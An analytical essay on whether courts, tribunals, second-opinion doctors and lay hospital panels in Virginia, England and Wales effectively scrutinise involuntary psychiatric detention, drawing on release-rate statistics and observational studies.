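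The other explanation is selection. Hospitals discharge patients who recover, so the case for detention is strongest for those who return to court, and there is less to argue about. If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when researchers compare patients with similar symptoms. The evidence at repeat hearings should also be at least as good as at first hearings, because the patients' problems are plainer and the hospital has had years to document them.

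Patients at first and repeat hearings differed. The researchers rated behaviour as normal in 70% of patients at first hearings and 32% at repeat hearings, and command of English as normal in 74% and 39%. A lawyer may reasonably spend less time interviewing someone who can barely speak, but this cannot excuse all of the neglect. Lawyers conferred or tried to confer with only 18.5% of repeat patients. Even if all of those patients had a normal command of English, at least half of the repeat patients with normal English had a lawyer who never tried to talk to them.

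The missing evidence also fits routine better than the selection of stronger cases. If the cases were stronger, someone should have been able to describe the patient's incapacity, yet this happened less often. One could reply that nobody described the incapacity because it was obvious to everyone in the room, and that may be true for some very disabled patients.

*Length of Hospitalization and Outcome of Commitment and Recommitment Hearings* (1992), also based on three months of hearings at a large Virginia state hospital, found that hearings became shorter and less adversarial the longer a patient had been there. Acute symptoms became rarer over the same period and signs of chronic schizophrenia more common. Both explanations predict this pattern, so it doesn't help to choose between them. To do that, researchers would need to compare first and repeat patients who were equally ill. (The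 same problem arises with people who approve an AI agent's actions more readily as the day goes on, since they may be tired or the later requests may be safer.)

One of the 184 repeat patients went free, and that patient was one of only two in the whole study who had hired a private lawyer. As with the patients in Wenger and Fletcher's study, the lawyer may not be the reason for the release.

Even if selection explains the low release rate, that would not show that the commitments were sound. Parry and colleagues thought that patients with the chronic conditions typical of repeat hearings could almost always be treated somewhere less restrictive than a state hospital, and that few of them were dangerous. If so, a high share of the recommendations at repeat hearings may have been mistaken, and a release rate of 0.5% would mean that the court caught almost none of those mistakes. But the community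 often had nowhere to put these patients. A judge who found that no alternative existed may have been applying the law correctly, and a court could not fix the shortage. At 7% of repeat hearings, the judge did ask hospital staff to take some action before the next one, such as looking for another placement.

### The statewide survey of 2007

Virginia's chief justice asked judges to fill in a two-page form on every commitment hearing in May 2007, and they returned forms for 1,526 hearings. Unlike the 1988 study, which covered one hospital, the survey covered the whole state, but it relied on judges to describe their own work. It also came a month after a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech. A judge had ordered him into outpatient treatment in 2005 and nobody had made sure he went, so judges had more reason than usual to be cautious.

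Hearings were still short. The Washington Times (2007) reported that, in preliminary figures for about 1,400 hearings, roughly 60% took less than 15 minutes and almost all took less than half an hour. At Western State in 1988, 53% of first hearings had taken 15 minutes or less.

Judges committed a smaller share of patients in 2007 than at Western State's first hearings in 1988, but the share who stayed in hospital was similar. According to the Virginia Commission on Mental Health Law Reform's *Report of the Task Force on Civil Commitment* (2008), judges ordered involuntary commitment in 49.2% of cases in 2007, compared with 69.5% in 1988. Another 29% of patients entered hospital voluntarily, compared with 6.3% in 1988, so the total who stayed was 78.2% in 2007 and 75.8% in 1988. The different mix of hospitals makes any trend uncertain, but the fall in commitments doesn't show that judges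 were sending more people home. Voluntary patients weren't necessarily free to leave either, because the judge could require them to stay for up to three days and then give 48 hours' notice before leaving.

Judges dismissed 14.6% of cases in 2007. In some of these cases the judge was agreeing with the examiner, because patients generally had to stay in hospital until a judge ordered their release, even if the examiner thought they did not meet the legal grounds for commitment.

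Review may have become weaker in one respect. The examiner took part in the hearings at Western State, but in 2007 examiners attended only 64.3% of hearings across the state. In the rest, the patient's lawyer had the examiner's written report but could not question the examiner about it. Examiners received $75 a case, and the task force believed that many spent only minutes with the patient and the records. Patients could appeal, but only two appeals reached the circuit courts that month.

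Outcomes varied widely between places. The rate of involuntary commitment ranged from 10.5% to 100%, and the dismissal rate from zero to 60%. The Virginia Commission on Mental Health Law Reform's *Civil Commitment Hearings* also found wide local variation in 21,549 first hearings between July 2009 and June 2010. The court in Dinwiddie committed 317 of 320 patients, while the court in Galax dismissed 476 of 556 cases. The court in Staunton, home to Western State Hospital, dismissed one of 129 cases.

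Mental illness cannot vary that much from one Virginia town to the next. For *Virginia Civil Commitment Procedure and Practice*, Merfish (2010) interviewed judges and mental health staff and concluded that the way a judge ran the hearing might affect the outcome more than anything else. For example, some judges let patients choose voluntary admission at the end of the hearing, once it was clear that the alternative was commitment, while others offered the choice only at the start. Local hospitals and screening agencies also differed in whom they sent to court and how they paid for care, so we cannot tell from the figures which judges were scrutinizing their cases. But the figures make it hard to believe that courts across the state were applying one legal standard with equal care.

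The Virginia Commission on Mental Health Law Reform's *A Preliminary Report and Recommendations* (2007) proposed cutting the maximum first order from 180 days to 30 so that patients who stayed in hospital would see a judge again sooner. By the time Merfish wrote, the limit was 30 days. This brings the second hearing forward by up to five months, but it is still a repeat hearing, and lawyers and examiners had done least at repeat hearings in 1988. Patients change less in a month than in several years, so if scrutiny had already fallen by the second hearing, the cause would more likely be routine than change in the patients. The court statistics for 2009–10 leave out repeat hearings, so they cannot show whether scrutiny had fallen.

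## England's tribunal: release rates and cases that end before a hearing

The Virginia studies followed cases only once they reached a judge. In England, most patients have to apply for a hearing, and official figures from the First-tier Tribunal (Mental Health), which reviews detention, show what happens to them while they wait. The latest figures are in *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* (2026), the annual report of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England.

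### From application to decision

In 2024/25, the tribunal received 29,335 applications about detained patients. Applicants withdrew 5,969 of them (20%). In another 9,323 cases (32%), the patient's clinician, normally the treating psychiatrist, ended the detention before the hearing. Panels released 1,631 patients and refused to release 15,326, so 9.6% of decided cases ended in release.

Clinicians therefore discharged almost six applicants for every one that a panel released. Some of these patients may have stayed in hospital voluntarily after their detention ended.

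The release rate depends heavily on the patient's legal category. Section 2 patients are in hospital for assessment. Most "other unrestricted" patients are there under section 3, which allows treatment for up to six months at first, and the doctor can renew it. This group also includes offenders whom a court has sent to hospital without extra controls. Restricted patients are offenders over whom the Ministry of Justice has special control because of the risk they pose. People on community treatment orders live outside hospital under conditions, and their doctor can recall them.

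| Legal category | Applications | Applicant withdrew | Clinician discharged first | Tribunal released | Tribunal refused | Release rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2 | 10,326 | 1,244 | 3,662 | 621 | 5,185 | 10.7% |
| Other unrestricted | 15,842 | 3,715 | 5,652 | 421 | 8,761 | 4.6% |
| Restricted | 3,167 | 1,010 | 9 | 589 | 1,380 | 29.9% |
| All detained patients | 29,335 | 5,969 | 9,323 | 1,631 | 15,326 | 9.6% |
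| Community treatment orders | 4,869 | 879 | not given | 122 | 3,554 | 3.3% |

In its commentary, CQC puts the success rate of restricted patients at around 37%, but its table shows 589 releases and 1,380 refusals, a rate of 29.9%. *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24* gave around 30% for the previous year, which matches the 540 releases and 1,260 refusals in that year's table. The other rates changed little between the two years.

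The 4.6% for other unrestricted patients may be slightly too low. The tribunal reports 9,182 decisions for this group but only 8,238 cases heard. It says it cannot separate community patients from this group when it counts completed hearings, and the same problem may affect its count of decisions. If that count includes all 3,676 decisions on community orders, the release rate would be 5.4% for other unrestricted patients and 11.4% for all detained patients. Both rates would still be far from the rate for restricted patients.

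### Why restricted patients have the highest release rate

Panels released restricted patients nearly three times as often as section 2 patients and more than six times as often as other unrestricted patients, even though courts impose restrictions on patients who might harm the public.

The most likely reason, as with the London figures, is that treating psychiatrists can discharge unrestricted patients themselves but need the agreement of the Secretary of State for Justice to discharge restricted patients. *Updates to the Mental Health Act now in force*, a briefing by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes how clinical teams seek a conditional discharge through that minister. Clinicians discharged 35% of section 2 applicants and 36% of other unrestricted applicants before the hearing, but only nine of the 3,167 restricted applicants. According to Jewell and colleagues, the tribunal accounted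 for 68% of restricted patients' discharges to the community in 2009.

This rule could produce the whole gap even if panels were no more willing to overrule doctors about restricted patients than about anyone else. If section 2 patients also needed a tribunal's permission to leave, the 3,662 whom doctors discharged would have gone to a hearing. If panels had agreed with the doctors every time, the section 2 release rate would have been 45% instead of 10.7%. The same calculation gives 41% for other unrestricted patients.

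Restricted patients had the highest release rate at hearings, but the order reverses when discharges by clinicians are also counted. About 41% of section 2 applications and 38% of other unrestricted applications ended with the patient discharged by a clinician or released by a panel, compared with 19% of restricted applications.

Panels can also grant restricted patients, but not others, a conditional discharge, which lets the patient leave under conditions. Of the 589 releases, 516 were conditional, including 78 that the panel deferred. The other 73 were unconditional, which is 3.7% of decisions and well below the rate for section 2. A nervous panel may find it much easier to approve a supervised release than an unconditional one.

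Withdrawals explain less of the difference. Restricted patients withdrew 32% of their applications, while section 2 patients withdrew 12%, and if the weakest cases drop out, the release rate among the rest goes up. But even if every restricted patient who withdrew had gone to a hearing and lost, the release rate for restricted patients would still have been about 20%.

The contrast seems to be smaller in Wales, which has the same Act but its own tribunal. The Mental Health Review Tribunal for Wales' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 83 releases and 769 refusals in 2024/25, a release rate of 9.7%, almost the same as in England. It does not break these down by category, but it lists 11 conditional and four absolute discharges from that year's applications, and 103 completed hearings for restricted patients. If all 15 discharges went to restricted patients, their release rate was around 15%.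 The numbers are small, and the discharge and hearing counts cover slightly different cases, but they suggest that the rule about who can discharge a patient does not guarantee a rate as high as England's.

### Would the patients have left anyway?

The figures for unrestricted patients could mean that tribunals have far more influence than their release rate suggests. A psychiatrist who wants to keep a patient detained has to justify it to an independent panel, and some may decide that they no longer can. The North Carolina lawyers reported something similar when they saw psychiatrists change their minds after a subpoena. If this happened in even one in six of the 9,323 English cases, the prospect of a hearing ended about as many detentions as hearings did.

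The Welsh figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. In 440 (84%) of the 524 cases that closed because the hospital had discharged the patient, the discharge came after the tribunal had set a hearing date. But the Welsh tribunal must schedule section 2 hearings for no later than seven days after the application, so most applicants quickly have a date whatever their doctor is thinking.

Patients also recover, which could account for many of the discharges. Section 2 detention lasts at most four weeks. If half of section 2 patients leave detention within two weeks, at a steady rate, about 29% of those still detained would leave in any given week, whether or not they had applied for a hearing. If the typical wait for a hearing is a week, the tribunal would then account for little of the English figure of 35%. If it takes three weeks for half of them to leave, only 21% would leave in a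 week, and the tribunal's influence could be considerable. CQC does not say how long its applicants waited or how quickly similar patients left without applying.

Clinical differences could also explain part of the contrast with restricted patients, who tend to recover slowly and stay for a long time. In the London study by Jewell and colleagues, about 72% of the patients who had a hearing were restricted, and the median stay at the start was already 505 days. Even if doctors had been free to discharge restricted patients, fewer of them would have become ready to leave during a wait of a few weeks.

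But clinical differences alone are unlikely to explain the drop in clinicians' discharges from 36% to 0.3%. Psychiatrists supported release for 21 (28%) of the 75 London patients for whom their advice is on record. Most of those 21 probably had to go to a hearing because their psychiatrist could not discharge them alone. If they had been unrestricted, many would have been counted as discharges before a hearing.

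In the London data, a third of releases (nine of 27) went against the psychiatrist's advice. If that share held nationally for restricted patients, about 196 of their 589 releases would have gone against advice, or 10% of all decisions about them. This is close to the section 2 release rate of 10.7%, where a panel that releases a patient is usually overruling the doctor. The estimate is rough because it relies on one London hospital trust, but it gives no reason to think that panels are more independent when the patient is restricted.

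Researchers could test whether upcoming hearings prompt doctors to discharge patients by studying postponed cases. Wales recorded 228 postponements among that year's cases. If hearings have this effect, discharges should cluster just before the original date and drop when the hearing is postponed, whereas postponement should make no difference if patients are just recovering. The 2025 Act may strengthen any such effect, because it will require responsible clinicians to review a patient's care and treatment plan when they learn that a tribunal will consider the case.

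### What predicted release in London

The London study comes close to testing a separate question, whether panels gave the psychiatrist's opinion more weight than the facts behind it. Its odds ratio of 30 for the psychiatrist's support is very imprecise because the study had so few patients (the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 124). The model that left out the psychiatrist's advice is more informative, because it estimates how much each fact about the patient mattered after adjusting for the others. In that model's adjusted results below, an odds ratio under 1 means that release was less likely.

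| Factor | Adjusted odds ratio for release | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra point on the clinical scale of the HCR-20 | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.95 |
| Each extra point on the risk scale of the HCR-20 | 0.79 | 0.57 to 1.09 |
| Verbal aggression only, compared with none | 0.24 | 0.04 to 1.29 |
| Attempted or actual violence, compared with no aggression | 0.09 | 0.01 to 1.02 |
| Any leave from the ward | 1.48 | 0.20 to 11.24 |

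The HCR-20 is a tool for assessing the risk of violence. Its clinical and risk scales cover things that can change, such as the patient's insight and response to treatment. Each extra point on the clinical scale cut the odds of release by about a third. Violence on the ward had the largest effect, although its confidence interval just includes no effect. In the raw figures, panels released 20 of 37 patients with no recent aggression and two of 19 who had been violent or tried to be. Age, ethnicity, diagnosis and the original offence did not predict release, but quite large effects could go undetected in a sample of 79.

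The model correctly classified 86% of the patients whom panels kept in hospital and 72% of those they released. Predicting detention for everyone would have been right 65% of the time, so the facts about the patients made the predictions considerably more accurate.

These results cannot show how much the psychiatrist's opinion mattered in its own right. Jewell and colleagues left it out of their model because they wanted to identify things that patients could change, and because it overlapped with the other factors. For example, psychiatrists were much less likely to support release if the patient had been violent. A model with both the recommendation and the facts of the case, like the one in Hiday's second North Carolina study, would have tested deference more directly, though 79 patients might have been too few to give a clear answer.

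The panels may have been more responsive to the facts than the study suggests. The researchers recorded each patient's behaviour at the start of the study, a median of 222 days before the hearing. Some patients must have improved or got worse in the meantime, and the panel would have had newer information. The researchers also had no data on matters outside the ward, such as whether a hostel had a place for the patient. A panel might have kept a patient in hospital who was well enough to leave because no hostel had a place.

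### When the psychiatrist did not attend

An audit in Cambridge suggests that it mattered whether the psychiatrist came to the hearing. *Mental health tribunals* (Dibben, Luen Wong and Hunt, 2005) reviewed the documents from every hearing in the area over 12 months. Panels found that a quarter of the patients did not meet the legal grounds for detention and released them, and the absence of the responsible doctor was significant in this group. Attendance should make little difference if panels simply approve whatever the psychiatrist has written.

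The most natural explanation is that nobody was there to answer the panel's doubts. An English panel includes a psychiatrist, but it must release the patient if those doubts remain. North Carolina judges in 1975, by contrast, often accepted a form from a psychiatrist who did not attend.

However, the psychiatrists may have skipped hearings where they thought the case for detention was weak or did not much mind losing, so their absence may not have caused the releases. The published summary gives no counts and does not compare patients who were equally ill, so it cannot show how large any effect was.

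Dibben and colleagues concluded that half of the releases were premature, judging by how patients fared soon afterwards, and recommended better reports and risk assessments. If they were right, panels were releasing some people because the hospital had presented its case badly. The panels were testing the grounds for detention, but the accuracy of their decisions depended on the evidence the hospital provided.

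The outcomes do not show whether those decisions were wrong. A patient who relapsed after a few weeks may still not have met the legal grounds for detention on the day of the hearing. It would also help to know how often patients relapsed after their own doctors discharged them, because a similar rate would mean the panels' judgement was no worse than the doctors'. Patients detained longer before the panel released them kept up better with their aftercare, which could mean that early release was risky or just that the hospital had more time to plan. The audit also came from a service that detained relatively few patients, and Dibben and colleagues warn that it may not represent others.

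### Has the release rate fallen?

Some lawyers believe that tribunals used to be much more willing to release patients. Eldergill (2023), in *Mental Health Legislative Reform*, recalls that the release rate was 25% when he began practising in 1985 and says it was around 6% in 2023. Eldergill chaired the working group on tribunals for the independent review that led to the 2025 Act, so his recollection deserves some weight, but he gives no source for either figure.

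Eldergill's 25% and 6% may not measure the same thing. In 2023/24, panels released 1,568 patients, which was 5.5% of applications but 10.0% of decisions. His 6% is close to the share of applications. If his 25% was a share of decisions, the rate has fallen to about 10%, which is still a large drop but smaller than he suggests.

If the release rate fell, most of the fall must have happened before 2013/14, when the official rate was already 9%. For that year, Jewell and colleagues quote official release rates of 22% for restricted patients, 10% for unrestricted patients and 9% overall. An overall rate cannot be lower than the rates for both groups, so these percentages must have different denominators. The apparent rise for restricted patients, from 22% then to 30% now, may therefore not be real.

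A fall in the release rate would not prove that panels had become more deferential. Applications in England and Wales rose from 904 in 1980 to 31,469 in 2014. If only patients with strong cases applied in the early years, the rate would have fallen as patients with weaker cases began to apply, even if panels' standards had not changed. But in 2001 the law on undecided cases changed to favour the patient, which should have raised the rate.

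Eldergill argues that tribunals have also lost their discretion to release patients who still meet the grounds for detention. The Act still appears to give them this power, but he says the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals, effectively removed it in a case involving the Betsi Cadwaladr health board. He thinks that decision was wrong. If the decision did have that effect, some of the fall reflects a narrower power to release rather than a change in how closely panels examine the evidence.

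The tribunal moved most of its work online in 2020, and CQC reports that video hearings have had no effect on discharge. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that panels find it easier to refuse patients on a screen. But CQC publishes no comparison of similar cases, and the catch rate could change even if the release rate did not. For example, video might make it harder for patients to persuade the panel but easier for the panel to question a busy psychiatrist, and these effects could cancel out.

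### More hearings under the 2025 Act

The 2025 Act will bring more cases to the tribunal, and sooner. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' summary, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), sets out the main changes. Section 2 patients will have 21 days to apply instead of 14. Section 3 patients will be able to apply within three months instead of six, and if they do not, they will get an automatic hearing after three months and then every 12 months. For restricted patients in hospital, the longest gap between hearings will fall from three years to one.

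Automatic hearings matter most for patients who would never apply. CQC is concerned that hospitals are unlawfully detaining too many people, especially on wards for older people and among those who cannot understand their rights. A system that relies on applications is likely to miss many of these patients. The effect of automatic hearings on the release rate is hard to predict. The rate could rise if panels find many unlawful detentions, or fall if nobody wants to contest most of the new cases.

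The UK government's *Mental Health Bill Implementation Policy Paper* estimated that the whole Act would take around ten years to implement, and gave 2027/28 as an indicative date for the first major reforms, including the new grounds for detention. More frequent hearings will come later, because the government first has to train enough clinicians and tribunal members. In April 2026, a health minister answering a question about the *Mental Health Act 2025* said the priority for the year was to update the Code of Practice, the official guidance for staff. Mental Capacity Law and Policy reports no timetable for most of the remaining changes.

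The extra hearings will also take up psychiatrists' time. RCPsych's *Reform of The Mental Health Act in England and Wales* forecasts that preparing for and attending tribunals will be the main source of additional work. Doctors could respond by discharging more patients before the hearing, or by missing more hearings. Either could change the release rate even if panels judged the evidence as they do now.

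Since February 2026, a tribunal has been able to discharge a restricted patient from hospital under conditions that still deprive the patient of liberty. The conditions must be necessary to protect someone else from serious harm, and the arrangement must be no worse for the patient's mental health than staying in hospital. These patients can ask the tribunal to review their case after six months, and the government must refer them to the tribunal after 12 months if they have not had a hearing. If the tribunal counts these decisions as conditional discharges, the release rate for restricted patients will include some people who have left hospital but are still deprived of their liberty.

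## Psychiatrists, second doctors and lay members as reviewers in England

Virginia's judges seem to have relied on an outside clinician to test the hospital's case. English tribunals include the outside expert on the panel, as one of the three voting members is a consultant psychiatrist. Two other kinds of reviewer check English psychiatrists' decisions. A second-opinion doctor must approve some treatment given to patients who do not or cannot consent, and panels of local people appointed by the hospital can discharge most detained patients. The three kinds of reviewer work under different rules, and second-opinion doctors do not deal with detention at all, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what a reviewer's expertise adds.

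### The psychiatrist on the tribunal

In the 1990s, the tribunal's psychiatrist, known as the medical member, had to examine every patient before the hearing and form an opinion of their mental condition. The medical member then helped to decide the case, and so was in effect judging their own evidence.

Richardson and Machin observed 50 hearings and the private deliberations afterwards in 1997–98, and interviewed 37 tribunal members, patients' representatives and office staff. In half the cases, the medical member gave the other two members a view of the patient's mental state before the hearing began, although official guidance said this was usually inappropriate. One medical member explained how they got round the guidance: "I always avoid the word opinion". No medical member directly stated a clinical opinion during the hearings, so patients' representatives had to guess it from their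 questions. In the private deliberations, medical members gave a view of the patient's mental state in 30% of cases and of the prognosis in 58%.

No panel made a decision that its medical member opposed. This may not be deference, because the researchers do not report how often the other two members initially disagreed. But one case is hard to explain except as deference. All the evidence at the hearing supported discharging a patient who was willing to stay on voluntarily in a staffed unit. In the deliberations, the medical member surprised the other two by saying the patient was still a high risk, and the panel refused to discharge.

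The other two members had apparently just followed a different doctor, whose opinion the patient's representative never had a chance to question. In official statistics the decision would still look independent, since the panel went against all the evidence it heard at the hearing. Secrecy could also work in the patient's favour. In another case, the medical member argued in private, where the treating psychiatrist could not reply, that a woman's symptoms came from misusing her medication and not from a mental disorder. This contradicted almost everything the witnesses had said.

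Panel members divided the questions roughly by profession. The table gives the share of the 50 hearings in which the medical member and the panel's lawyer asked about each subject.

| Subject | Medical member | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 68% | 52% |
| Diagnosis | 60% | 50% |
| Type and dose of medication | 34% | 4% |
| The legal grounds, put as a set of formal questions | 6% | 48% |

The lay member never put the formal legal questions.

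### How expertise moves deference

A lawyer can notice that a psychiatrist's report contradicts itself or omits what the patient did, but will struggle to tell whether the diagnosis is wrong. Another psychiatrist may be able to. The Mental Health Lawyers Association described a case in which the treating psychiatrist suspected emerging schizophrenia, and the panel's medical member, also a psychiatrist, suggested a short-lived psychosis caused by drugs. The panel released the patient. Without the medical member, it might never have considered that drugs were the cause.

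However, panel members who cannot judge the treating psychiatrist's diagnosis cannot judge the medical member's either. If they follow the medical member on every clinical question, the panel will catch only the clinical errors that this doctor catches and will adopt any new ones the doctor makes. This is still better than following the treating psychiatrist, because the patient gets a second opinion. But it is a much weaker check than three people testing the evidence, and two doctors with the same training may well make the same mistakes.

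Earlier research also found that doctors had a strong influence. *Balancing individual rights with public safety* (Thom, Black and Panther, 2013) reviewed 50 papers on tribunals, most of them from the United Kingdom, and describes a 1981 study in which Peay set up mock tribunals. The detaining hospital's report influenced members' decisions most. Within the panel, the medical member's opinion carried more weight than the lay member's, even when the medical member was in the minority. Perkins, who studied real tribunals, found that medical members sometimes gave a direct opinion but could also hint at one, or supply the framework in which their colleagues interpreted the evidence. A lay member might find such a framework hardest to resist because it does not sound like an opinion.

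A second expert does not necessarily help the patient. *A new appraisal of Mental Health Review Tribunals* (Grounds, 1989) summarizes Peay's later research on real tribunals, which included a detailed analysis of two groups of 40 patients in high-security hospitals. Tribunals followed the treating psychiatrist's advice in more than 80% of hearings. When they did not, they usually wanted to keep the patient in hospital longer than the psychiatrist thought necessary. They also used disagreements between doctors as a reason for detention, since a panel that heard conflicting opinions could not be satisfied that the patient was free of mental disorder.

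Peay did this research before the law on undecided panels changed in 2001. A medical member who disagrees with the treating psychiatrist's diagnosis should now make release more likely, and the London panels did overrule psychiatrists more often to release patients than to detain them. But Peay's patients were in high-security hospitals, where panels had more reason to be cautious, so the change in the law may not explain why the London panels differed from Peay's.

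The evidence that doctors dominate panels is thin. The Law Society of Scotland's *Bias and mental health tribunals*, a defence of having psychiatrists on panels, points out that very few studies have looked at how tribunals reach decisions, and that some people with experience of tribunals think the lawyer dominates. Richardson and Machin needed consent from the tribunal members and the patient to attend each hearing, so they may have missed the worst panels, and the members knew someone was watching.

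Almost nobody suggests that the lay member dominates. Lay members told Richardson and Machin that they had to guard against the doctor having too much influence. Thom and colleagues cite an Australian study in which lay members asked the fewest questions. The other members still valued their judgement of patients' behaviour and said hearings would be more legalistic and more psychiatric without them.

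### Should the medical member examine the patient?

The rules have changed since 1998, partly to address hidden opinions. According to the Tribunal Procedure Committee's *Responses to the consultation on possible changes to the Tribunal Procedure* (2018), panels now disclose the medical member's provisional view at the start of the hearing. The patient's lawyer can then respond to it, but still cannot cross-examine the medical member. Even after this disclosure, the medical member could reach a new view later and mention it only in private.

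Examinations have also become less common. Until 2014, the medical member examined every patient. Since then, the member has examined section 2 patients unless they object, and other patients only if the tribunal orders it or the patient or their representative asks at least 14 days before the hearing (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2014).

In 2017, the tribunal's two most senior judges and its chief medical member proposed abolishing the examination. They called it a "judicial anomaly" because they knew of no other three-person panel in which one member could talk privately to one side before the hearing. They said that outcomes were similar with and without an examination, and that a single meeting of about 45 minutes might influence a section 2 panel too much. They also wanted to save money by having a judge decide section 2 cases alone, which would be possible if no medical member had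 to examine the patient. They argued that experienced judges were well able to assess medical evidence.

Respondents to the consultation opposed abolishing the examinations by 153 to 16. Most of the 194 responses came from tribunal members, including 62 from medical members, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the Royal College of Psychiatrists, the charity Mind and many patients' lawyers also opposed abolition. One medical member wanted to keep the examinations even though they reduced the number of days that doctor could sit.

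The claim about outcomes deserves more attention than it got. The tribunal's leaders had noticed that some lawyers always asked for an examination and others hardly ever did. If having an examination depends on the lawyer's habits rather than the patient's condition, then comparing release rates with and without one is a reasonable test of whether it makes a difference. But as Mind pointed out, nobody had published the figures.

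Even identical release rates would not show that an examination makes no difference, because it can change decisions in both directions. One tribunal judge gave an example of each. In the first, a section 2 patient had moved to a general hospital for physical treatment, and the psychiatric team arguing for detention had not seen him for days. The medical member visited, found him much better, and the panel released him. In the second, the medical member found a history of suicide attempts in the patient's records that the hospital's reports had left out. Without that information, the panel might have ended the detention. If cases like these were equally common, the examination would improve decisions without changing the release rate.

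Neither discovery seems to have needed much psychiatric expertise. A lawyer with access to the records could have found the suicide attempts, and a lay visitor might have noticed that the first patient had improved. The medical member learned something the hospital had not told the panel by going to look. The examination therefore combines a doctor's judgement with information that does not come through the treating team. The two could be separated, because a panel could give any of its members access to such information.

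Examinations stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. That September, a new direction allowed them only in exceptional circumstances, and three judges in turn refused one to a 19-year-old who was too anxious to speak easily in front of a group. On appeal, the Upper Tribunal held in her case, *EB v Dorset Healthcare NHS Trust and the Lord Chancellor* (2020), that a direction could not narrow the rule, so judges could refuse an examination only if it was impracticable. The right to an examination still seems to be in place, since the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Delegation of judicial functions to staff* (2025) authorizes tribunal staff to order examinations under the same rule.

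### Second-opinion doctors

Second-opinion doctors review treatment rather than detention. CQC appoints these consultant psychiatrists, who have the same expertise as the treating psychiatrists whose plans they check. After three months, medication requires a certificate from one of these doctors if a detained patient does not consent or lacks the capacity to consent. Electroconvulsive therapy and significant changes of treatment also require a certificate. The second doctor can approve all, part or none of the plan.

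CQC reports the results of 10,851 completed requests in 2024/25:

| Outcome | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| Approved without change | 79% |
| Slightly changed | 17% |
| Significantly changed | 3% |
| No certificate issued | 2% |

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

CQC takes the changes as evidence that the service is an important safeguard, but the strength of that evidence depends on what counts as overturning a recommendation. Second-opinion doctors refused or changed about 21% of plans, compared with 16% of recommendations for the London tribunal panels. Without slight changes, the doctors' figure falls to about 5%, including the roughly 2% of plans they refused outright.

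A slight change shows that the doctor read the plan closely enough to find something to alter, which is more than an approval shows. Lowering the maximum dose of an antipsychotic, for example, could count as slight and still spare a patient serious side effects. But a slight change might also just correct the paperwork, and CQC does not say how many changes were of each kind.

Slight changes are also easy for a reviewer to make. A tribunal that disagrees with a psychiatrist about detention usually has to end it and accept the risk. A second-opinion doctor with a small doubt can trim the plan, leave the patient's treatment largely as it was and cause a colleague little offence. We should therefore expect more changes from second-opinion doctors than from tribunals, even if both are equally careful. Treating psychiatrists could also learn to expect some trimming and ask for more leeway than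 they need. Reviewers might then change a fifth of plans every year with almost no effect on the treatment patients receive.

The 79% is just as ambiguous. Most of those plans may have been sound, particularly as the treating psychiatrist has usually had three months to see how the patient responds. But a reviewer from the same profession, though well placed to notice a colleague departing from normal practice, is badly placed to notice that normal practice is wrong. If most psychiatrists overestimate a drug's benefits, most of those giving second opinions will too.

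Patients are often unable to challenge a recommendation when no one else does. Most requests concern people whom staff have recorded as lacking the capacity to consent, and most consultations take place online.

Hospitals must also report back on treatment that a second-opinion doctor has certified, and a panel of clinicians reads the reports in something close to an audit. About one in five of the 3,758 reports in 2024/25 needed some follow-up. For example, the panel asked whether patients on high doses of antipsychotics were getting the necessary physical health checks, and questioned how long some patients had been taking drugs for agitation. The second-opinion doctors had not necessarily missed anything, because the problems may have arisen after they certified the plans. But if CQC traced each serious query back to the original certificate, it could begin to estimate how many flawed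 plans the doctors had approved without change.

Many patients never reach this review. In 2024/25, hospitals or doctors cancelled 4,351 of 15,999 requests, most often because the patient had left hospital. CQC notes that some of these patients may have been treated without consent for their whole detention and never had a second opinion. Those on community treatment orders waited an average of 94 days for an assessment. The 2025 Act will shorten the time doctors can treat a detained patient without consent before needing a certificate, and CQC expects demand to rise significantly. Consultant psychiatrists are already scarce, so the service may have to choose between longer waits and quicker reviews.

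### Panels of local people

The third kind of reviewer may have no psychiatric training. *Local, democratic community justice in the Mental Health Act 1983* (Webb, 2023) describes the panels of "associate hospital managers" who can discharge patients against medical advice under section 23 of the 1983 Act. The hospital's governing organisation appoints these members of the local community to use its legal power of discharge, and they have no role in managing the hospital.

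Patients can ask the panel for a hearing at any time. The panel also reviews every renewal of detention and cases where the treating psychiatrist has blocked a relative's attempt to discharge the patient, and it can take up cases on its own initiative. It cannot release restricted patients by itself. Discharge requires a majority of at least three members, and panels usually have only three, so in practice one doubtful member is enough to keep the patient in hospital.

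Parliament first gave this power to local magistrates in 1808, and people have long suspected that the lay reviewers rarely use it. Evidence to a royal commission in the 1920s suggested that they did not discharge patients very often. There are still no national statistics on their decisions, although the government estimated in 2004 that panels had held about 10,000 hearings in the previous year, roughly as many as the tribunal. According to Webb, the few local figures for the release rate range from 2% to 8.4%.

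Several official reviews have proposed removing the panels' power to discharge patients. In 2018 the Independent Review of the Mental Health Act argued that the panels duplicated the tribunal's work, used scarce resources and were likely to agree with the treating psychiatrist. It said patients usually had no lawyer at these hearings, or had a trainee who was practising for the tribunal. It wanted panel members to become hospital visitors who would write reports but have no power of discharge. Yet it admitted, "We do not know how many hearings take place a year".

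Webb, who sits on one of these panels, called the proposal a leap in the dark. He argued that a low release rate is not necessarily a problem, because treating psychiatrists should already have discharged the patients with the strongest cases. In one small study, 27% of requests for a hearing led the psychiatrist to discharge the patient. If panels released between 2% and 8.4% of the remaining patients, about 28% to 33% of those who asked for a hearing were discharged by either the psychiatrist or the panel.

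That is a fair criticism of the Review, but it does not show that the panels work. As with the tribunal's applicants, some of the 27% would have recovered and left anyway. The figure also reflects the effect of expecting a hearing, and a psychiatrist might respond the same way however uncritical the panel was. Webb's other argument is about legitimacy. He compares the panels to magistrates and juries, and thinks the community should have a say when the state locks someone up. Even if he is right, that does not show that the panels catch mistakes.

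The panels' independence also varies. Lancaster University's *Hospital Manager Panels under the Mental Health Act 1983*, a summary of Webb's research, reports that appointments, training and procedures differ between hospitals, and that in some places the organisation's board members sit on the panel, where they review detentions by their own staff. Webb also disputes that the panels are made up of lay people, because nobody has collected much information about the members' backgrounds.

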